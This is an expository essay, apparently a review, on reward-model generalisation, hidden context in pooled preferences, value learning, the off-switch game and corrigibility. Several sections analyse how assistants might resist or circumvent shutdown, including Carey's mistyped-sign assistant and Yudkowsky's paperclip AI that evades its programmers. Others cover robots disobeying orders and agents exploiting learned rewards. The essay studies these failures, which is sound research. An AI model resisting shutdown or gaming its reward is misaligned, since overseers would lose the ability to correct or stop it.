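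This is some of the best evidence that pretraining supplies part of what generalises, since the models transferred better when training on comparisons preserved more of what they had learned in pretraining. But in one case, the larger model did worse than its teacher on a new collection however strong the penalty was. Le and colleagues caution that the collections differ in several ways, so they can't say which difference causes the failures, and none of their models had more than 8 billion parameters.

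How well a reward model appears to generalise depends heavily on the test. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had ten reward models score responses to 1,000 varied prompts, then picked out the cases where two models disagreed most. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, decided which response was better. The best reward model agreed with it in 92% of its contested cases and the worst in 25%. The worst did much better on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. The model with the best score on pairs in Zhou and Li's test came seventh of the ten.

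The ten figures average almost exactly 50%, as we would expect when each case compares two models that disagree. The test leaves out the many cases where the models agree, so the 25% doesn't mean that this model is usually wrong. The judge was Claude, so Luo and colleagues measured agreement with an AI model's preferences, not people's. But if reward models had all learned the same thing about what people want, their ranking shouldn't depend so heavily on the test.

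Some reward models carry over well to new material. *OpenReward* (2025) describes one that looks up evidence before it judges long, factual answers. After training on only 27,000 examples, it clearly outperformed rival models on benchmarks unlike its training data. Like the rewards that Fanconi and colleagues learned from worked solutions, it applies a standard that nearly everyone shares, since people want answers to be true whether they prefer a formal or a chatty style.

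### One score for many people

Training a single reward model on comparisons from people who want different things causes a further problem. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a comparison but isn't in the reward model's input. The annotator's identity is usually hidden context, because developers pool comparisons without recording who made them.

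In their example, a company trains a chatbot to help American students apply to college. Pell Grants help students from low-income families pay for college, but well-off students would rather not read about them. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 when the chatbot mentions the grants, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning them is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 on average, so the chatbot should do it. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving them out, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the response with the grants a reward 1.4 lower, and RLHF teaches the chatbot not to mention them.

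The reward model makes this mistake because it treats the share of votes as the strength of a preference. If one person chooses A over B 73% of the time, we can reasonably infer that she slightly prefers A. If 73% of people always choose A and 27% always choose B, the comparisons show the same 73% share for A, but some of those people may care a great deal about the choice.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled comparisons rank responses by a voting rule called the Borda count, which is the average share of people who prefer a response to each of the alternatives. This has some odd consequences. Suppose a medical chatbot can answer a question plainly (A), with one caveat (B) or with many caveats (C). Of the annotators, 60% prefer A to B and B to C. The other 40% prefer B to C and C to A. Then the scores are

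A: (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6

B: (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7

C: (0.4 + 0.0) / 2 = 0.2

The reward model ranks B first, even though 60% of people prefer A to B. If nobody had written C, it would have ranked A first. So what the chatbot learns about A and B depends on which other responses happened to be in the data.

It also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60% who like plain answers pretended to prefer C to B, B's score would fall to 0.4 and A would win.

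Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover people's average preferences, even from unlimited comparisons. They also showed that the ranking is correct if, roughly, people disagree to the same degree and in the same way about every response. This condition may nearly hold for small matters of wording, but it doesn't hold for responses about Pell Grants.

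The remedy they propose is a reward model that gives each response a range of scores instead of one. In the simpler version, each response has a mean μ and a spread σ, and the probability that people prefer a to b is

Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ is a sign that people disagree about the response, or judged it by different standards. Developers can then look at such responses more closely, or have the chatbot avoid any response that scores very badly with some people. For example, a response with a mean of 1.5 and a spread of 1 scores −0.8 at the bottom 1% of its range. One with a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.2 scores 0.5 there, so a cautious chatbot would choose it.

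They tested this on a well-known set of comparisons that Anthropic collected. One group of annotators judged which response was more helpful, and another judged which was less harmful. They trained a reward model on both sets of judgements without labelling which was which, then tested it on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers.

| Trained on | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with annotators about helpfulness |
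|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single scores | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, ranges of scores, cautious choice | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious version roughly halved the rate of harmful preferences with little loss in helpfulness. But a range of scores shows only that people disagree, not which of them is using the chatbot, so the college chatbot couldn't use it to work out whether this student needs a grant.

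### Learning one user's preferences

To help that student, the chatbot would have to learn about her in particular. She might say that her family has little money, or reveal it indirectly by asking about the cheapest way to get to an interview. A good human adviser would remember this when discussing fees later. According to the central argument, we can't assume that an assistant will infer a preference from one task and use it in another.

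Zhou and Li's benchmark doesn't test this, because its prompts include the user's preferences. A reward model could get a perfect score without being able to infer anything from a user's earlier behaviour. The household benchmark ADAPT comes closer, but all of its hidden preferences concern meals.

A convincing test must separate what an assistant learned about one person from what it already knew about people in general. If 80% of users like short answers, an assistant that always gives short answers will satisfy them without learning anything about them individually. The test should therefore focus on the other 20%. It might show the assistant a few emails in which one of these users kept adding detail, ask for a travel plan, and compare that plan with one written without the emails. The difference would measure what the assistant learned from the emails and applied to the travel plan.

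Such a test should also include people who act alike in the first task but want different things in the second. One person might buy cheap beans to save money, while another buys them because the shop is on her way home. The best response would be to ask each person about their goals, and an assistant that confidently gives both the same financial advice has overgeneralised, even if the advice suits one of them.

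If the woman explains why she buys the beans, a language model can interpret her explanation at once and apply it to her savings, which few of the earlier assistants could do. This is real generalisation across tasks, and probably the strongest part of the case for chatbots. But she has done the difficult part herself, by telling the assistant which of her reasons apply elsewhere.

### Principles that nobody had to infer

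Chatbots behave well in so many tasks partly because developers write down how they should behave, not because the chatbots infer what people prefer. For example, OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that requires its models to be honest. A chatbot that is equally honest about coffee and pensions may be following a rule that its developer chose for every task.

Written instructions also shape the comparisons. The annotators in Anthropic's data chose the more helpful or the less harmful response because the researchers asked them to, just as the contractors in 2017 chose the clip that better fitted a description. Their choices reflect both what they like and how they understood the instructions. When a reward model fitted to such data generalises, it may be generalising the instructions.

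Good conduct in many tasks is weaker evidence that a chatbot has learned people's preferences if someone specified that conduct in advance. The source of a chatbot's honesty, for example, affects what we can infer from it, even if it may not matter to a user. Still, a general principle settles very few cases by itself. A chatbot can't work out from a principle of honesty alone whether to mention a typing error in a letter of condolence that has already been posted, so it also has to rely on what it has learned about people.

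### Predicting what people want and acting on it

A language model can learn what people want without acting on it. From the same text, it learns what a lonely pensioner hopes for and how a fraudster would exploit those hopes. Training to predict text makes the model good at writing both characters, so later training has to make it act in the pensioner's interest.

Social media companies could face the same gap. Shah suggested on TalkRL that they might one day train their recommender systems to promote posts that people predict would improve a user's well-being. A company could accurately model these predictions and still rank posts by the attention they attract, if that earned it more money. He hoped that if companies were shown to be able to afford the alternative, regulators could at least require it.

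In RLHF, the reward model predicts what people would prefer and the chatbot learns to score well on those predictions, which isn't quite the same as learning to do what people would prefer. Suppose one response in a hundred is bad but has some feature that makes the reward model rate it above all the good ones. A chatbot that picks a response at random gives a bad one 1% of the time. If it writes 100 responses and picks the one with the highest score, it gives a bad one 63% of the time. The reward model is equally accurate in both cases, but picking the highest score favours the responses it overrates. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues saw agents exploit weaknesses in a learned reward in a similar way, and found that they could prevent this by continuing to collect comparisons as the agents improved.

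Researchers can test for the gap in two separate conversations with the same model. In one, they describe the woman and ask whether she would want to know that a savings account charges a fee for early withdrawals. In the other, they have the model recommend an account to her. If it predicts that she would want to know about the fee but recommends the account without mentioning it, the omission isn't due to a wrong prediction of her preferences. If it predicts wrongly, training it to give her preferences more weight would not be enough.

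## Does an assistant need to know general preferences?

An accountant can do a client's taxes well for twenty years without knowing what she would give up for her children or how she feels about lying to friends. If an assistant could be useful in the same way, it might not matter much that success in one task teaches it little about what a person wants in others. It could learn each new goal as it came up, ask when it was unsure, and stop when told to.

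### Narrow and ambitious value learning

In *Ambitious vs narrow value learning*, Paul Christiano describes a spectrum of what people might mean by an AI that learns what they want. At the ambitious end, the AI works out what a person wants in the very long run. If she died tomorrow, it could go on pursuing her goals, and it might spend years on projects that she would never have chosen but that served those goals better. A narrow learner works out what she is trying to do now, along with the smaller wishes that guide how she does it. For example, it learns that she wants an appointment on Tuesday and doesn't want to inconvenience anyone, or that she wants to fix a bug without creating new ones.

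Rohin Shah's *What is narrow value learning?* uses the term more loosely, for any method that produces the behaviour people want in a limited domain, with no expectation that it will work in new circumstances. A program that copies how the woman makes her coffee is narrow in Shah's sense, although it has learned none of the subgoals Christiano has in mind.

Ambitious learning requires answers to questions on which people are unsure or contradict themselves, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's. The learner would then have to extend those answers to unforeseen technologies and to the question of which creatures matter. Christiano suspects that in many of these cases the person has no single preference to learn, and he sees no clear way to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power.

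Christiano thinks the narrow approach would take us surprisingly far. It looks limited because machines may one day make much better long-term plans than people can, and people will want to use them. But people have clear goals that are useful whatever else they want, such as gaining resources, understanding the world and keeping control of their AI systems. An assistant could use its full abilities to pursue these goals and let the person decide later what the resources are for. It could help her think by correcting mistakes that she would recognise as mistakes, without knowing what she should conclude. Someone with good help on many small tasks may also be able to carry out far more sophisticated plans than she could alone.

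An assistant of this kind could look after the woman's savings without knowing what sort of old age she would choose after years of reflection. It could protect the money from fraud, explain how much she might lose in a bad year, and ask how large a loss she would accept.

This is a good argument that assistants don't need ambitious learning. But Christiano's narrow learner knows much more than the goal of the current task. It also knows to keep the person in control and to avoid inconveniencing anyone, and these are general preferences because they apply to every task.

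### What a request leaves out

Someone who asks an assistant for coffee doesn't add that it should avoid knocking over a child on the way to the kitchen. She leaves out many such conditions because any person would take them for granted.

Asking can't fill all of these gaps. If the assistant's reward function has no term for the child's safety, no answer about the child could change its plan, so an assistant that weighs the value of information won't ask. The assistant has to treat the child's safety as something the person it is helping might care about, even though it doesn't have to know the answer in advance.

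Designers can write many of these conditions down as rules, as they do with honesty. Rules help less with preferences that are both general and personal, such as a person's attitude to risk or to tobacco shares. For those, much depends on whether the assistant checks with the person at the right moments and accepts their corrections.

### The off-switch game

Stuart Russell proposes making the assistant uncertain about the reward. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off because, as he puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine that pursues a person's reward without knowing exactly what it is may have a reason to let that person switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a small assistance game.

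The assistant is considering an action whose value to the human is U. Only the human knows U. The assistant can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a rational human lets it go ahead when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative, so waiting gives her the good outcomes without the bad ones.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through Russell's example of an assistant that might book Alice an expensive hotel. The assistant considers every value from −40 to 60 equally likely for what the booking is worth to her, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If it asks first, she has a 0.6 chance of accepting, and the bookings she accepts are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The table adds Neth's more confident assistant and a third that is sure Alice would like the hotel.

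| Possible values of the booking | Book at once | Ask first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 to 90 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human the gain is

Δ = min{P(U > 0) E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) E[−U | U < 0]}

The first term is what she gains compared with switching the assistant off, and the second is the harm she avoids compared with letting it act unasked. Δ is the smaller of the two, because an assistant that didn't ask would have taken the better of those two options. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the assistant thinks the action could be either good or bad.

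These figures assume that answering a question does not reduce Alice's reward. If it reduced her reward by 1, the assistant in the middle row would book without asking.

They also assume that her answer is reliable. Neth points out that a noisy connection might turn a yes into a no. If a fraction e of answers arrive wrong, asking is worth 18 − 26e to the first assistant and 40.5 − 41e to the second. The first should therefore ask if fewer than about 31% of answers are wrong, but the second only if fewer than about 1.2% are. An assistant that is certain what the human wants should defer only to a perfectly rational human. This is sometimes the right result. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't let him switch it off.

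For an assistant whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the paper gives

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction)

where π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead and π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U. A correction is any choice of hers that overrules the assistant's best guess. The first term is larger when the assistant is less certain and when her choices depend more strongly on what the action is worth to her. The second is the loss that the assistant would expect if corrections came at random, like lightning.

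A designer could make the assistant defer more by making it less certain than its evidence justifies, but this also makes it less useful. In the paper's simulations, people gained most when the assistant's uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty did more harm when the assistant had more actions to choose from.

### When the assistant knows something the human doesn't

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a well-designed assistant working with a perfectly rational human should sometimes act without asking. In the paper's example, the human wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained was written for 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely.

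| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she can't tell whether its code is legacy or modern. She says no on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and yes on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The pair earns 1 on average. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She then knows that any code it asks about is modern, so she can say yes only when her system will run it, and the average rises to 1.75.

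If the assistant could tell the human everything it knew, it could always defer to her without loss. But Garber and colleagues found that adding a limited ability to communicate, or giving the human more information, can make the best assistant defer less. In these games she benefits when the assistant doesn't ask. The danger is that an assistant with a mistaken model would use the same reasoning to bypass her.

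Neth adds that the case for asking depends on how the assistant makes decisions. The mathematics assumes that it maximises expected reward and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An assistant that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information because it might be misled. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a real assistant should allow for the possibility that it will update wrongly. Designers could avoid building assistants that give extra weight to bad outcomes. Neth accepts that this is reasonable but thinks it has a significant drawback, because many people are cautious in this way and might want their assistants to be too.

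### A plus sign for a minus sign

Ryan Carey raises a more practical objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). People most need an off switch when something has gone wrong with the system, and the mistake may be in the part that is supposed to make it defer. In his example, an assistant can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The human knows θ and recommends an action. In one case in ten, a programmer has mistyped the minus sign as a plus, so the assistant calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. This is either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so the assistant takes the risky action whatever the human recommends.

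When θ is 1, the risky action is really worth −50. In 5% of games, θ is 1 and the assistant is faulty, which reduces the average by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so she can't make the average positive with any policy. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the assistant decides whether to obey it, because the faulty assistant calculates that obeying would be a mistake.

If the designer instead forces the assistant to obey a shutdown command, she can recommend the safe action and shut the assistant down if it starts the risky one, which earns her 0.9 on average. This works only if the assistant can't avoid the situations where the switch operates. Carey considers rewarding the assistant for shutting down, but a large reward makes even a properly working assistant switch itself off. If the reward only matches what the assistant would have earned by continuing, even a trivial gain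 from circumventing the switch is enough to make it do so.

The theorems in the 2016 paper are correct if, as they assume, the assistant's model is right, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed the effects of a wrong model as future work. But Carey's point about when people need off switches still holds. Carey recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even if the prior or the reward function is wrong, and expects designers could build one within the assistance-game framework.

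Carey and Everitt (2023) prove in *Human Control* that an assistant will do no harm on average if it meets three conditions. It must shut down when the human asks, ensure that she asks whenever shutting down would be better for her, and always be able to shut down without harming her. A car that switched itself off in the fast lane would violate the last condition. To meet these conditions, the assistant needs some idea of what counts as harm, so even safe shutdown depends on a general preference.

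Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the assistant a small set of separate rewards in a strict order of priority instead of relying on uncertainty about the reward, and proves that these guarantee deference in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when to call on human oversight if people have time for only some of the decisions, also without inferring the human's reward. Approaches like these make it less important for an assistant to learn what a particular person wants, provided the designer gets the fixed priorities right.

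### Nothing left to ask

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that uncertainty can't make an assistant defer to a human forever. The assistant defers because the human knows something it doesn't, and it no longer has that reason once it has learned all it can from her. An assistant that can foresee this may avoid being switched off now, so that it can finish learning and then act on what it has learned. This objection is usually called the problem of fully updated deference.

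*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection with an AI that has three theories about what humans want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and the programmers rush to switch it off. The AI could let them, since they know what they want, but it could do better by its own standards if it kept out of their reach, found out which of the three they preferred, and then made as many as possible. All three theories are wrong, because humans don't want the universe filled with office supplies.

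In an exchange with Yudkowsky that the article reproduces, Russell replied that this outcome requires a prior that gives zero probability to what humans really want. With a broad prior, the AI would keep asking permission and acting cautiously until it converged on the right answer. Even if the prior excluded the true reward but included one close enough that pursuing it gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably be much better off than on their own.

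Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also thinks that any learning rule people now know how to write would settle on something far from human values, so the remaining error would be much larger than 0.1%. The article suggests that the dispute depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

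The evidence from assistants built so far favours Yudkowsky on the narrower question of what a prior can exclude, because their designers left out almost everything except the goal of the task. This doesn't rule out a broad prior, and a language model may help supply one. But Russell's 99.9% has to hold in the situations the AI later creates, and a reward nearly right in one environment can be badly wrong in another.

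*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates a robot that receives an order from a person at each step and chooses whether to follow it. As the robot learns the person's reward, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. If its model is right, it achieves more reward than a robot that follows every order, including the mistaken ones.

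If the robot's model leaves out features that the person cares about, the robot obeys less than it should, and it can do worse than a robot that always obeys. Irrelevant extra features make it more obedient and do little harm. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should risk including too many features rather than too few.

They also suggest a way for the robot to notice that features are missing. It obeys the first ten orders and checks whether a reward inferred from each order alone would have led it to take the same action. With a complete list of features, the actions should nearly always match. If they often don't, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this recovered much of the performance lost to the missing features. Carey replies that the check can't catch every error, because a robot that mistakes two different actions for one will predict the human's orders perfectly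 and still carry out the wrong action each time.

### Certain about coffee

An assistant that has worked on only one task is especially prone to this problem. Suppose the only goals it considers are tea and coffee. Making coffee is worth 2 if the woman wants coffee and −2 if she wants tea, and stopping is worth 0. As it starts the coffee machine, she shouts at it to stop because a child has put his hand under the spout.

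On the first morning, the assistant thinks the person is equally likely to want tea or coffee. If it models her as Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, her shout raises the probability that she wants tea from 0.5 to 0.88. Pouring coffee then has an expected value of about −1.5, so the assistant stops. After a month of coffee, it starts the morning 99% sure that she wants coffee. The same shout raises the probability of tea from 0.01 to only 0.07, and pouring coffee has an expected value of about 1.7, so the assistant treats the shout as a mistake and pours.

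The assistant is right that she wants coffee, and a month of evidence justifies its certainty. But its uncertainty about the drink was its only reason to listen to her. That was the wrong reason to stop on the first morning, and after a month of successful service the assistant no longer has it.

This argument combines results from several sources, none of which contains it in full. Milli and colleagues show that missing features make a robot too ready to disobey, and "The Off-Switch Game" warns that an overconfident assistant will be hard to correct. Neither compares one task with another or separates task goals from general preferences. The office-supplies story comes closest, because its programmers realise that the AI cares about their favourite colour but does not understand what they want in general. The claim that an assistant may mistake certainty about a task goal for certainty about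 everything that matters is an inference from these results.

Milli and colleagues' check wouldn't protect the child either. A list containing tea and coffee explains every order the woman gives on an ordinary morning, so the assistant would pass the check.

A broader list would help. Suppose the designer adds a 5% chance each morning that something else makes going ahead worth −20, and scales down the probabilities of tea and coffee to match. After the shout, the probability of this rises to about 29% and going ahead is worth about −4.6, so the assistant stops, although it knows nothing about children.

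The limits on what behaviour can reveal then become useful, as they do in inverse reward design. If θ includes the woman's attitude to financial risk, the assistant will still be uncertain about it after a month of making her coffee, so it will have a reason to ask when she hands over her savings. An assistant can therefore do good work without knowing someone's general preferences, as long as it represents them as unknown and can treat that person's corrections as evidence about them.

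### Are assistance games any use?

In these arguments, the assistant holds beliefs about θ and uses them to plan. Few people build AI systems that way, and researchers who have worked on assistance games disagree about how useful the framework is.

Rohin Shah divides the problem into deciding what an AI system should do and making it do that. Assistance games address the first part, because they describe a system that behaves like an assistant rather than an agent with its own fixed objective. Deep learning addresses the second, so designers can use it to solve assistance games. Shah has mostly stopped working on assistance games because he considers the second part more pressing. He also finds the framework more useful for thinking about how a system should behave once people are using it than about how to train it.

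Shah says today's chatbots are strongly "assistance-flavored" and counts this as a successful prediction. But he doubts that research on assistance games did much to make them that way, which makes the research look less useful in hindsight.

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, thinks assistance games are mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning. His view is hard to weigh because he gave it in a short message, with moderate confidence and no reasons. Researchers have since used neural networks to train assistants in these games, so he was wrong if he meant that the two can't be combined. But if he meant that the framework has had little influence on how companies train their leading models, Shah largely agrees.

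Lawrence Chan, who as a student worked with Hadfield-Menell on the bandit model of a person who is still discovering her preferences, has the most detailed criticism. In a 2026 retrospective, he writes that hardly anyone in AI safety built on that model. He thinks formalisms of this kind were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, and not very fruitful as theory. By 2022, the standard method was RLHF, which is much cruder because no human acts alongside the AI during training and the method doesn't represent people's uncertainty about their own preferences.

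The second part of his retrospective, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, reviews the bandit paper. Chan still thinks its central idea is good, because people often learn what they like by trying things. But he worries that the setting was too simple to be interesting, and says it isn't obvious how to build the idea into a practical algorithm. The paper avoids that question by using a neural network that learns a good policy by trial and error. He would have preferred a simple application with data from real people. The review gives a concrete example of the difficulty he describes, in which an idea is correct but nobody knows how to use it, though it doesn't return to the framework as a whole.

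In his 2021 interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell instead presented assistance games as a tool for analysing how people convey goals to machines. As such a tool, the framework can be valuable even if nobody trains a system with it. For example, the off-switch game made a vague hope about humble machines precise enough for Carey, Neth and others to find where it fails.

Work since 2025 has weakened the claim that assistance games are too hard to apply. *AssistanceZero* solved one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapted the framework to assistants that use ordinary language. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac found a class of games that can be solved quickly and exactly, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved guarantees for players who learn by repetition.

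The larger systems became practical partly by dropping a distinctive feature of the 2016 model, in which the human adapts her behaviour to teach the assistant. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues fix the user's policy in advance, with a language model playing the user, and *AssistanceZero* trains its assistant with a fixed model of a human builder. Both are therefore closer to the earlier hidden-goal model, which doesn't include this teaching. The recent theoretical work keeps the teaching but has so far been tested mainly in small games. Chan's verdict therefore looks too pessimistic about assistants that infer goals from a fixed model of the user, but it still largely fits two players who adapt to each other.
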